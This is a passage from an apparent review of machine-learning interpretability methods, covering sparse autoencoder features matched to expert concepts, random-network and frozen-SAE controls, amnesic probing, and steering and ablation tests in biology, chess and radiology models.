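That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't fully support it. The second SAE was trained on new data but had the same design and size, and the study did not use a linear probe to check whether Geneformer's activations contain the missing information in another form. TRRUST is incomplete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, which leaves few genes to compare with the list of targets. The check also works only if suppressing a transcription factor changes its known targets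 in leukaemia cells, and many of those targets may come from studies of other tissues.

Even so, the gap between the two results matters to anyone who uses the features to explain a prediction. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells, so a model can learn to group them without learning which one controls the others. A biologist who sees a strong "cell division" feature may reasonably infer that genes for cell division are active. But to infer that suppressing a particular regulator would turn those genes off, the biologist would have to assume that Geneformer has learned cause and effect, and there is little sign that it has. An explanation can therefore name the right concepts and still mislead a reader about the mechanism.

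The labelled features do affect the model's output, however. Kendiukhov set 50 of them to zero in Geneformer, one at a time, and compared the change in output for genes in the feature's labelled group with the change for other genes. The change was larger for the labelled group, with a median ratio of 2.36. The method itself produces some of this difference, because the label comes from the genes on which the feature is strongest, and removing a feature has the most direct effect where it was active. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which shows no preference for the labelled group, but that test used the same placeholder activity level for every gene.

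### Human concepts in AlphaZero, and concepts humans lacked

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, so any human concept inside it must have come from playing the game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for concepts ranging from whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to king safety and mobility. Chess engines can calculate these for any position, so the researchers could label as many positions as they needed.

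"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trained linear probes to predict each chess concept from the network's activations, at every stage of the network and at many points during its training. For many concepts, the predictions were more accurate from the activations than from the board AlphaZero received as input. The board already contains everything needed to work out the concept, so if a simple probe does better on the activations, the network has computed part of the concept. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

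McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on concept labels. The probes show that AlphaZero's activations contain information about the concepts, not that an unsupervised method would isolate them, although people sometimes cite the study as a case of a network rediscovering human chess. McGrath and colleagues also applied NMF without labels and found some factors related to the choice of move, a result they call preliminary. They add that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

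Their reason for looking for human concepts differs from the usual argument about recovery. They argue that if a strong network had nothing in common with human concepts, people would struggle to understand even a faithful explanation of its decisions. On this view, finding human concepts is a reason to hope that a faithful explanation could be understandable. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is faithful.

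In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguish the plan it chose from plans it considered and rejected, and preferred directions with few non-zero entries. They then kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if it helped another AI system that didn't know the concept solve a related task.

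The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen so it can regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four grandmasters found its moves more often in positions based on the same concepts.

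These concepts would have failed a test of agreement with existing chess terms. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles, so the individual ideas might match expert labels even though the combination has no name. Four players are a small sample, and some of their improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The players' success at predicting its moves also doesn't prove that AlphaZero chooses them using the direction the researchers found.

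### Features without a match

Fewer than 20% of *InterPLM*'s features match a Swiss-Prot concept across the layers. The rest could be noise, or they could respond to something real that the database omits or nobody has described yet. Some could also respond to something useful to the model but of no interest to a biologist, such as an amino acid's position in the chain.

The size of this group depends on the standard for a match. On the same ESM-2 model, Setlur and colleagues found a significant association with labels from InterPro, a database that combines several others, for 42–68% of the features in each layer they tested. When they added sequence patterns, position in the chain and the local shape of the protein, the total rose to 87–95%. But most of the associations with shape were weak. Only 5–18% of the features with such an association had an area under the precision-recall curve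 above 0.3, compared with about 0.01 for guessing. With 50,000 proteins, a feature's association can be statistically significant even if it leaves most of the feature's behaviour unexplained.

**Missing entries** are the easiest possibility to check, because another database may contain them. One *InterPLM* feature fires on a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Swiss-Prot label, and InterPro lists the pattern for the remaining protein, so the feature was right and the label was missing. Missing labels make the measured precision too low. If a feature fires on 100 proteins and 80 have the label, its measured precision is 0.8. If 15 of the other 20 should also have the label, its true precision is 0.95.

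A review of *InterPLM* on PREreview asks why the protein had no label, and suggests that BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably have supplied it. If so, the example still shows that the feature works, but not that the model detects more than simpler methods do. Other gaps in the labels affect far more than one protein. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short motifs in plants, animals and other complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, so features for motifs often have no entry to match.

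**Noise** is harder to rule out. *InterPLM* had a language model describe 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72. The correlation hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot, so features without a match can be about as predictable as those with one. But the researchers left out features that rarely activate strongly, and these may be the most likely to be noise.

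Setlur and colleagues tested whether the patterns hold in unfamiliar proteins, using sequences from microbes that nobody has grown or studied individually. They trained classifiers on Swiss-Prot proteins to use local shape to predict where a feature would fire, then applied them to the new proteins. In layer 6, the classifiers worked well for 420 features, about 4% of the dictionary. A pattern that was only noise would be unlikely to pass this test. Another AI system, AlphaFold, predicted the shapes, and its predictions are less reliable for proteins of this kind.

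Kendiukhov's check was weaker because almost any feature would pass it. Kendiukhov tested whether unlabelled Geneformer features tend to be active together with labelled ones, which might suggest related meanings, and 95–98.5% do. But each layer has only 6–12 groups of features that tend to be active together, and these groups contain nearly all the features. When Kendiukhov instead looked for unlabelled features that share their top genes, only 2–3% formed groups of their own. Kendiukhov concludes that most of the unlabelled features are probably not random noise, but that nobody has shown them to be biologically meaningful.

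A feature that matches no known concept needs evidence from outside the model before it counts as new knowledge. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and they treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some match bonds and positions already known to stabilise the protein, and others point to positions that nobody had linked to stability. The matches make the other features more credible, but experts interpreted all of them by hand. A laboratory could change the amino acids at the new positions and measure whether the nanobody becomes less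 stable, much as the grandmasters' puzzles tested whether AlphaZero's concepts were useful to people.

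## Comparisons with untrained networks and random features

A match with an expert concept is evidence about what a network learned only if the match would be less likely without the learning. If a researcher replaces a chest X-ray network's weights with random numbers, trains a new SAE on its activations, and finds a feature that matches effusion as well as the trained network's feature did, the new match must come from the X-rays or from the search for a matching feature. A control like this estimates one of the terms in Bayes' rule, the probability of a match when the explanation contains nothing about the trained network.

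### The origin in saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of control for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly matter most to a prediction. The first test replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of the original. For example, if a map stays the same when the new network is trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the original network relates scans to diagnoses.

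Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, but they seemed convincing because they still highlighted the object in the photograph.

For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the maps stayed similar if the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. When the comparison took this into account, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

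The result also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. If an image contains only one object, a map from a random network will probably highlight it too, so a fair test needs images with more than one object.

### Two parts to randomise

A concept explanation depends on both a network and a discovery method, and a researcher can randomise either. These invented F1 scores for effusion show why it helps to do both.

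| Network | SAE | Best F1 for effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 0.60 |
| Trained | Random | 0.25 |
| Random | Trained on the random network | 0.55 |

The match with effusion depended heavily on training the SAE but hardly at all on training the network, so it mostly reflects how effusion looks on X-rays. Comparing the trained SAE only with a random SAE would not show this.

### SAEs on random networks

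Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of each of a range of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model, one had its initial weights from before training, and two had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones.

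A second language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens (words or pieces of words) marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a version that gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction scores were also often similar between trained and random versions.

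Features in the random models tended to fire on one token or a few, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". These are the easiest features to describe, because "fires on this word" is a complete description. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

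A description can hide this difference. One feature in a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but a language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The same could happen if a language model used radiologists' reports to name a medical feature.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had already run this control on a one-layer language model. With random weights, many features fired on single tokens, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts Heap and colleagues' results but attributes them partly to how the team wrote and scored descriptions. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers",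 but later changed the title to one about the metrics. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

The problem also occurs outside language models. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) examined a network that analyses the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The paper compared SAEs trained on this network with SAEs trained on an untrained copy and on shuffled activations. Standard SAE quality scores did not separate the trained network from either control.

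### Why simple properties survive

A random network has learned nothing, but it still passes on information from its input. Suppose the activations entering a layer are H = ZD, and the layer multiplies them by a random table W:

HW = (ZD)W = Z(DW)

The scores Z are the same as before, and only the dictionary has changed. In the effusion and drain example, W might turn the feature (2, 1, 0) into (2, 2, 2) and the feature (0, 1, 2) into (2, 4, 0). The activation (4, 3, 2) then becomes (6, 8, 4):

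(6, 8, 4) = 2 · (2, 2, 2) + 1 · (2, 4, 0)

If an input is twice one feature plus once another, a random linear layer changes the direction that represents each feature, but the output is still twice the first feature plus once the second. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may therefore be able to recover concepts after a random layer if the input is already a sparse sum of them. Real layers also include non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random layers with such a step seemed to preserve the sparse structure and sometimes to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or strengthening this structure explains their results on Pythia.

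Tokens fit this explanation because each one enters a language model as a fixed list of numbers, as amino acids do in *InterPLM*'s protein model. Concepts such as protein domains and the positions of chess pieces depend on combining many parts of the input, which random weights are very unlikely to do correctly. These concepts therefore matched far less well or not at all when the network was untrained or scrambled.

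Pleural effusion probably falls in between. A large effusion whitens the base of the lung, and even a random network's activations will vary with brightness there. Telling effusion apart from a collapsed lung that whitens the same area should require more learning, so a feature that separates the two would be stronger evidence than one that separates effusion from normal X-rays.

### SAEs with frozen parts

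Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In February 2026 they published results for two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the dictionary of directions. They trained three baselines on the same data as the full SAEs:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
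- **Frozen encoder:** each feature responds to a fixed random combination of the activation's numbers, while its threshold and the dictionary learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but training pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point drops below 0.8.

The main comparison covers interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model used descriptions of features to predict which passages would activate them, and its accuracy was 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. For sparse probing, a probe used the single best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, and its accuracy was 0.69 for the baseline and 0.72 for the full SAE. The causal editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, and checks whether the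 model's answer about the country changes while its answer about the language spoken there stays the same. The baseline scored 0.73 and the full SAE 0.72.

These figures use the best baseline for each score. No single baseline achieved all three, as the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show.

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
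| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 in the probing test. With one feature, the frozen decoder therefore kept 87% of the full SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen encoder kept 62%. The frozen decoder's directions in this table have the same covariance as real activations, so they aren't completely random and contain some information about the network.

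The editing scores are harder to interpret. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the full SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One baseline on Llama reconstructed nothing and was at chance in the probing test, yet it scored 0.485. The results from these two layers are therefore weak evidence on whether random features can edit a model. In layer 12 of Gemma, where the full SAE did well, only the soft-frozen baseline had a comparable score.

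Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say their baselines "match" full SAEs. Across the layers and baselines they tested, full SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs each. But many of the differences are small, and a researcher who reported a probing score of 0.69 without a baseline would probably present it as a success.

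The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for matches with expert labels. F1 and AUROC depend on when a feature fires, which both decoder baselines can learn freely. The frozen encoder fixes the firing patterns in advance, apart from the threshold. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, so random firing patterns are much harder to describe than the headline figure of 0.87 suggests.

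Korznikov and colleagues have also narrowed their conclusion. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the November 2026 revision, they criticise the evaluation methods and say that this criticism is not a verdict against SAEs.

### Can the soft-frozen baseline still learn?

The soft-frozen baseline produced the most striking scores, but critics can object that it isn't random. Its encoder learns without restriction, and its directions can move further than a cosine similarity of 0.8 might suggest. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and c a concept's direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The feature can move to

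d = 0.8r + 0.6c

This vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its similarity with the concept is 0.6. The best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with a given concept.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of being able to line up exactly with a given concept. That is correct if concepts have arbitrary directions, but a feature can be useful without lining up exactly. Their tests with stricter limits partly answer this objection. Raising the minimum similarity to a feature's starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. However, even a limit of 0.95 lets a feature reach a similarity of 0.31 with a concept.

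The soft-frozen baseline keeps an SAE's decoder directions close to their starting values, and it was introduced because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn in a similar way. After 5% of training, one SAE had already reached most of its final explained variance while most of its directions had barely moved. However, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that a decoder that was free to move had a median similarity of only 0.23 with its starting directions. In the paper's test, which measures the effect of removing features, a trained dictionary did 2.1 times as well as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as well as a soft-frozen one. If the two ratios are comparable, the soft-frozen SAE did about 1.8 times as well as the untrained one, which suggests it had learned a lot. The paper also reports that the result depends on how tightly the baseline is frozen.

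The soft-frozen baseline is therefore useful for testing whether an SAE needs to learn precise directions, but it is a poor estimate of how well an SAE would perform without learning.

### *RumiFold*'s untrained dictionary

In *RumiFold*, the protein-folding language model from November 2026, 13.7% of SAE features had a biological label after function training, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary of the same size. If chance produces labels at the same rate in the trained dictionary, it accounts for about 8% of that dictionary's labelled features.

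The labelling rule makes the ratio between the two percentages less informative than it looks. A feature gets a label only if it predicts the concept on held-out proteins better than the untrained dictionary does. This is a sensible way to remove weak matches, but it almost guarantees that few untrained features will pass, so the low figure of 1.1% isn't an independent result.

This control randomises only the dictionary, so it doesn't show that *RumiFold* had to learn the concepts. The SAE on *RumiFold*'s input had an even higher share of labelled features. Most labelled features in *RumiFold* detect a family or domain. About one in a hundred responds to a specific kind of site, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96) or cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75). *RumiFold* has dedicated features for more domains, binding sites and active sites than its input does, which is better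 evidence that the model itself contributes something.

### Which results survive randomisation

Scores that don't refer to a specific concept are the most likely to stay high without training. Reconstruction and the accuracy of written descriptions can stay high when the network is random, and one of the scores Klotz and colleagues tested was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones. Looking at images isn't a much better way to tell trained SAEs from random ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison on the image network CLIP, some trained features showed clearer concepts, but many in the middle layers were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' comparison with labels did separate trained from untrained SAEs on the same type of network.

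Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used a language model to name SAE features from clinical-trial documents, and kept a name only if a second language model could use it to find the passages that activated the feature. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed. The share of features that could be named was roughly half as large for a random dictionary or the network's raw neurons, so a good name is only weak evidence that the SAE learned something.

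Trained features have a clearer advantage on tasks that require finer distinctions. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match corresponding entries, including biomedical terms from different vocabularies. It scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. On the biomedical tasks, the SAE's average score was 0.10 to 0.13 higher than that of a random dictionary with the same size and sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites another test that distinguishes trained dictionaries from frozen ones, using a known circuit in a language model.

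Other results do not need a trained dictionary. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect traces of further training in a model, then detected them just as clearly with random directions. The paper concludes that the detection is not evidence about SAE features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary without training an SAE, using the weights with which a language model chooses its next token. This dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy in sparse probing. Because those weights come from the trained model, the result casts doubt on the need for an SAE, but not on whether the network learned the concepts.

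### Matching the control to the claim

| Claim about effusion | Control it needs |
|---|---|
| The SAE isolates effusion better than arbitrary features would | An untrained SAE and a frozen-encoder SAE on the same activations |
| The network learned to represent effusion | A new SAE on the same network with random weights |
| The network learned it from the diagnosis labels | A new SAE on a network trained with shuffled labels |
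| Different training runs find the same feature | The similarity between random dictionaries |
| The output depends on the feature | A change to the feature, compared with the same change to random features |

A control that randomises the network should keep the weights on the same scale as the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that their rescaled random models behaved more like the trained model than the model at initialisation did. Random noise is not a substitute for an untrained SAE. The noise features in the ECG study contained no information about the recordings, so comparing against them could rule out luck but couldn't show how well an arbitrary combination of activations would do.

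Agreement between runs needs its own control because reconstruction can be misleading here as well. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training, reconstruction could appear to have settled while the similarity between dictionaries from different runs was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

A feature's match with an expert concept can pass comparisons with both an untrained SAE and a randomly initialised network without showing that the network's output depends on the feature. Suppose a hospital takes a network that has learned to recognise fluid and trains only a new output layer to detect effusion, and that layer ends up relying on the drainage tube. The fluid feature would disappear if the network's weights were random, and an untrained SAE might never isolate it. But removing the feature from the trained network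 would not change the effusion output.

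## Whether changing a matched feature changes the output

To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and measure what happens to the output (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026).

### Removing, keeping and adding features

Ablation removes a feature by setting its score to zero. The reverse test keeps a few features and sets all the others to zero. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation.

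In the effusion and drain example, each unit of the effusion feature adds 1 to the effusion output and each unit of the drain feature adds 2. Suppose the network diagnoses effusion when the output is above 3.

| Edit | Scores for effusion and drain | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (4, 3, 2) | 4 |
| Remove effusion | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | 2 |
| Keep only effusion | (2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | 2 |
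| Add 4 units of effusion to an X-ray with neither finding | (4, 0) | (8, 4, 0) | 4 |

Removing the effusion feature cancels the diagnosis, so the feature is necessary on this X-ray. It isn't sufficient, because keeping only this feature also cancels the diagnosis. Steering produces a diagnosis on an X-ray with neither finding, which shows that the rest of the network responds to this direction. But if the effusion score never reaches 4 on real X-rays, steering shows little about how the network normally makes a diagnosis.

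Edits with an SAE have a practical complication. An SAE never reproduces an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction can change the output even if the edit itself does nothing. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

a′ = a + α(z′D − zD)

Here z and z′ are the scores before and after the edit, D is the dictionary and α sets the strength. The experiments used models that write chest X-ray reports. Blending in the SAE's reconstruction, instead of adding only the difference, made the reports much worse once the reconstruction made up a quarter of the activation. But adding only the difference leaves in the activation any information about effusion that the SAE failed to capture, so the network may still be able to use it after the researcher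 has "removed" effusion.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

Researchers were removing information from activations before SAEs became popular. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses grammatical information that linear probes can read from its last layer.

Amnesic probing trains a linear classifier to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from BERT's representations, then removes the directions the classifier uses. It repeats this with new classifiers until one does no better than always guessing the most common answer. If BERT then predicts words less accurately, it may have been using the property.

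The drop could also come from damage to the activation, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its output layer, to test whether the missing property explains the loss. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
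|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which scores 59%, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions any worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property affected the predictions.

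In this experiment, however, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly to predict hidden words. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information.

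The large drops in the table are less reliable than they look. To remove grammatical relations, the method deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 74%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and found that, for two of the properties, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did. They then tried mean projection, which compares the average activation of each class with that of the others and removes one direction per class. Accuracy fell to 79% without grammatical relations and to 65% without detailed parts of speech, but stayed at about 94% when they removed the same number of random directions. BERT does seem to use both properties, but much less than it appeared from the original figures.

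Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The original phrase-boundary result is probably more reliable than the others, because a method that removes too much information should exaggerate a property's importance, yet removing phrase boundaries had no measured effect when the word was visible.

Whether a network uses a concept can also depend on the layer. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced another precise removal method, found that removing part-of-speech information affected BERT's output mainly at layer 11, although probes detected that information best in earlier layers. A researcher who chose the layer with the best match could therefore miss the layer where the information affects the output most.

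### Steering MAIRA-2

Amnesic probing needs labels to decide what to remove, but in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tested features that an SAE had found without labels. They studied MAIRA-2, the X-ray report model, which can also use earlier images and text, such as the reason for the examination. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer of its language model.

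GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, described each feature from 50 examples, half of which activated it strongly, then used the description to predict which of up to 200 other examples would activate it. Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but the test sets were mostly balanced, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Many descriptions were too general. For example, GPT-4o described 17 features in the same words, as comparing current and earlier images.

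Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text that MAIRA-2 processed, with a placeholder for each image, because they doubted that GPT-4o could interpret X-rays reliably. A feature that responds to something visible in the X-ray but absent from the text could get a poor description and a low score. As in *CXR-LanIC*, a "pleural" feature may also respond to words in the text rather than fluid in the X-ray.

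For the steering test, Bouzid and colleagues selected 67 features, most with an F1 above 0.85. They wanted to test the best case, so they included features that fire often, which had steered well in early trials, and left out some that seemed unlikely to affect the report. They added ten times a feature's direction to the activation at every position in the text, and generated reports for 7,906 X-ray studies with and without the change. GPT-4o then judged whether content related to the feature had changed (on target) and whether anything else had (off target).

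Changing the most precise feature, which represents clear lungs, produced purely on-target changes in 11.3% of reports. Across all the features, off-target changes were more common than on-target ones, and in about 35% of cases nothing changed.

Steering with the pleural effusion feature, which had an F1 of 0.84, produced on-target and off-target changes together in 27.4% of reports. No feature produced only on-target changes in more than 11.3% of reports, so this one changed the description of effusion in at most about 39%. In one example, the original report found no effusion and mentioned a possible infection at the base of the left lung. The steered report added a small left effusion and attributed the shadow mainly to atelectasis. The change to atelectasis counts as off-target, although atelectasis and effusion often occur together.

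Other side effects have no such explanation. Changing the features for rib fractures, scoliosis and telephoning a doctor with urgent results altered unrelated content in more than half of the reports and almost never altered the intended content. In one report, changing the telephone feature added a finding of a collapsed lung.

The scoring makes steering look somewhat worse than it is. If a report already describes effusion in both lungs, adding the effusion feature should change nothing. If the original report only notes that nothing has changed since the last X-ray and the steered one gives details, those details count as off-target changes. But the features were a favourable selection, so typical ones would probably do worse. Steering with random directions of the same length would help show how many of the off-target changes come simply from disturbing the model.

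The results for effusion show that the feature can affect what MAIRA-2 writes, but not that MAIRA-2 uses it to recognise fluid in an X-ray. A feature that only made the words "pleural effusion" more likely could produce the same changes.

### Good detectors can be poor controls

Bouzid and colleagues saw no strong link between how well GPT-4o could describe a feature and how well the feature worked for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In two Gemma 2 language models, few features scored highly as both.

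One input feature fires on the word "primary". Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". An output feature for "hair" did not fire mainly on that word, but steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Matching features to expert labels selects features that detect a concept well, which may not be the ones that directly influence the output.

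Arad and colleagues found input features mostly in the early layers and output features in the late ones. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. MAIRA-2's SAE was in a middle layer, which may be one reason steering with it worked poorly, although Arad and colleagues studied other models. Discarding features with a weak effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

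Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs on three language models. The rank correlation between how easy an SAE's features were to describe and how well they steered the model was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE whose features were easier to describe also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the features with the largest effect on the model's next word.

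Features chosen for one effect on the output may also have others. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues removed features one at a time from three X-ray report models and measured how the number of errors changed. They then suppressed the features that seemed to cause errors and strengthened those that seemed to prevent them. In one model, RadVLM, this led to 654 fewer missed findings but 1,112 more false ones. Significant errors rose by 635 in total, but the main quality score still improved from 27.7% to 28.8% because it gives extra credit for recovering a missed finding. Some individual features reduced one type of error and increased another.

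These side effects are hard to anticipate. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether simple measurements, such as how often a feature fires and which others fire with it, can predict which features will steer the model without side effects. The paper identifies no earlier method for predicting this without trying the features first.

### Ten features in a mammogram classifier

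Ablation is easier to interpret in a classifier, which has a single output to measure. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) studied classifiers built on Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and their reports. The classifiers detect masses and suspicious calcifications, calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. For each finding, Nakka tested one classifier that used the original network and one that used a version trained further on that finding.

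Nakka trained one SAE with 16,384 features on the last layer of the further-trained calcification network and used it for all four versions. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the AUC by less than 2% in every case, so the SAE kept most of the information the classifiers use.

Nakka then ranked the features twice, by their average activation on mammograms with the finding and on those without it. Keeping only the top ten or so from each list nearly restored the original AUC in several cases, and removing more than ten lowered it sharply. Ten from each list is at most 20 features, a tiny share of the dictionary.

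These results show that a small group of features is nearly sufficient for the classifier to rank the mammograms correctly, and that the classifier depends on this group. But these are the most active features, so removing them also removes a large part of the activation. A comparison with equally active features, like the one Zafeiriou and colleagues made for prostate grading, would show whether the choice of features matters.

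Some features in the group do not match the finding. One of the most active features for calcification, number 15699, responds to the mammogram's background. It stays active whether or not there is a calcification, both before and after the further training. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on irrelevant features.

The evidence is weak. If feature 15699 adds about the same amount to the output for every mammogram, it cannot change their ranking, so removing it would leave the AUC unchanged. Because Nakka removed features only in groups, the experiment doesn't show whether this is the case. Removing feature 15699 alone would test it directly.

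The text and the results table also seem inconsistent about which finding the features locate better. According to the text, 7 of the top 10 calcification features are strongly active inside the area marked by experts, while the mass features align only weakly. The table gives each feature's average precision at locating the finding, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the expert's box is at least 0.25. These are the scores for the networks with further training.

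| Finding | Top four features | Average of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.295, 0.316, 0.308, 0.286 | 0.17 |
| Suspicious calcification | 0.256, 0.007, 0.005, 0.007 | 0.11 |

Measured by IoU, the features locate masses better than calcifications, though none of the scores is high. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that calcification features are better aligned. That claim may describe the paper's example heatmaps rather than the whole dataset. Alternatively, the heatmaps may cover small calcifications but have a low IoU because they extend far beyond them.

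### Masking parts of the retina

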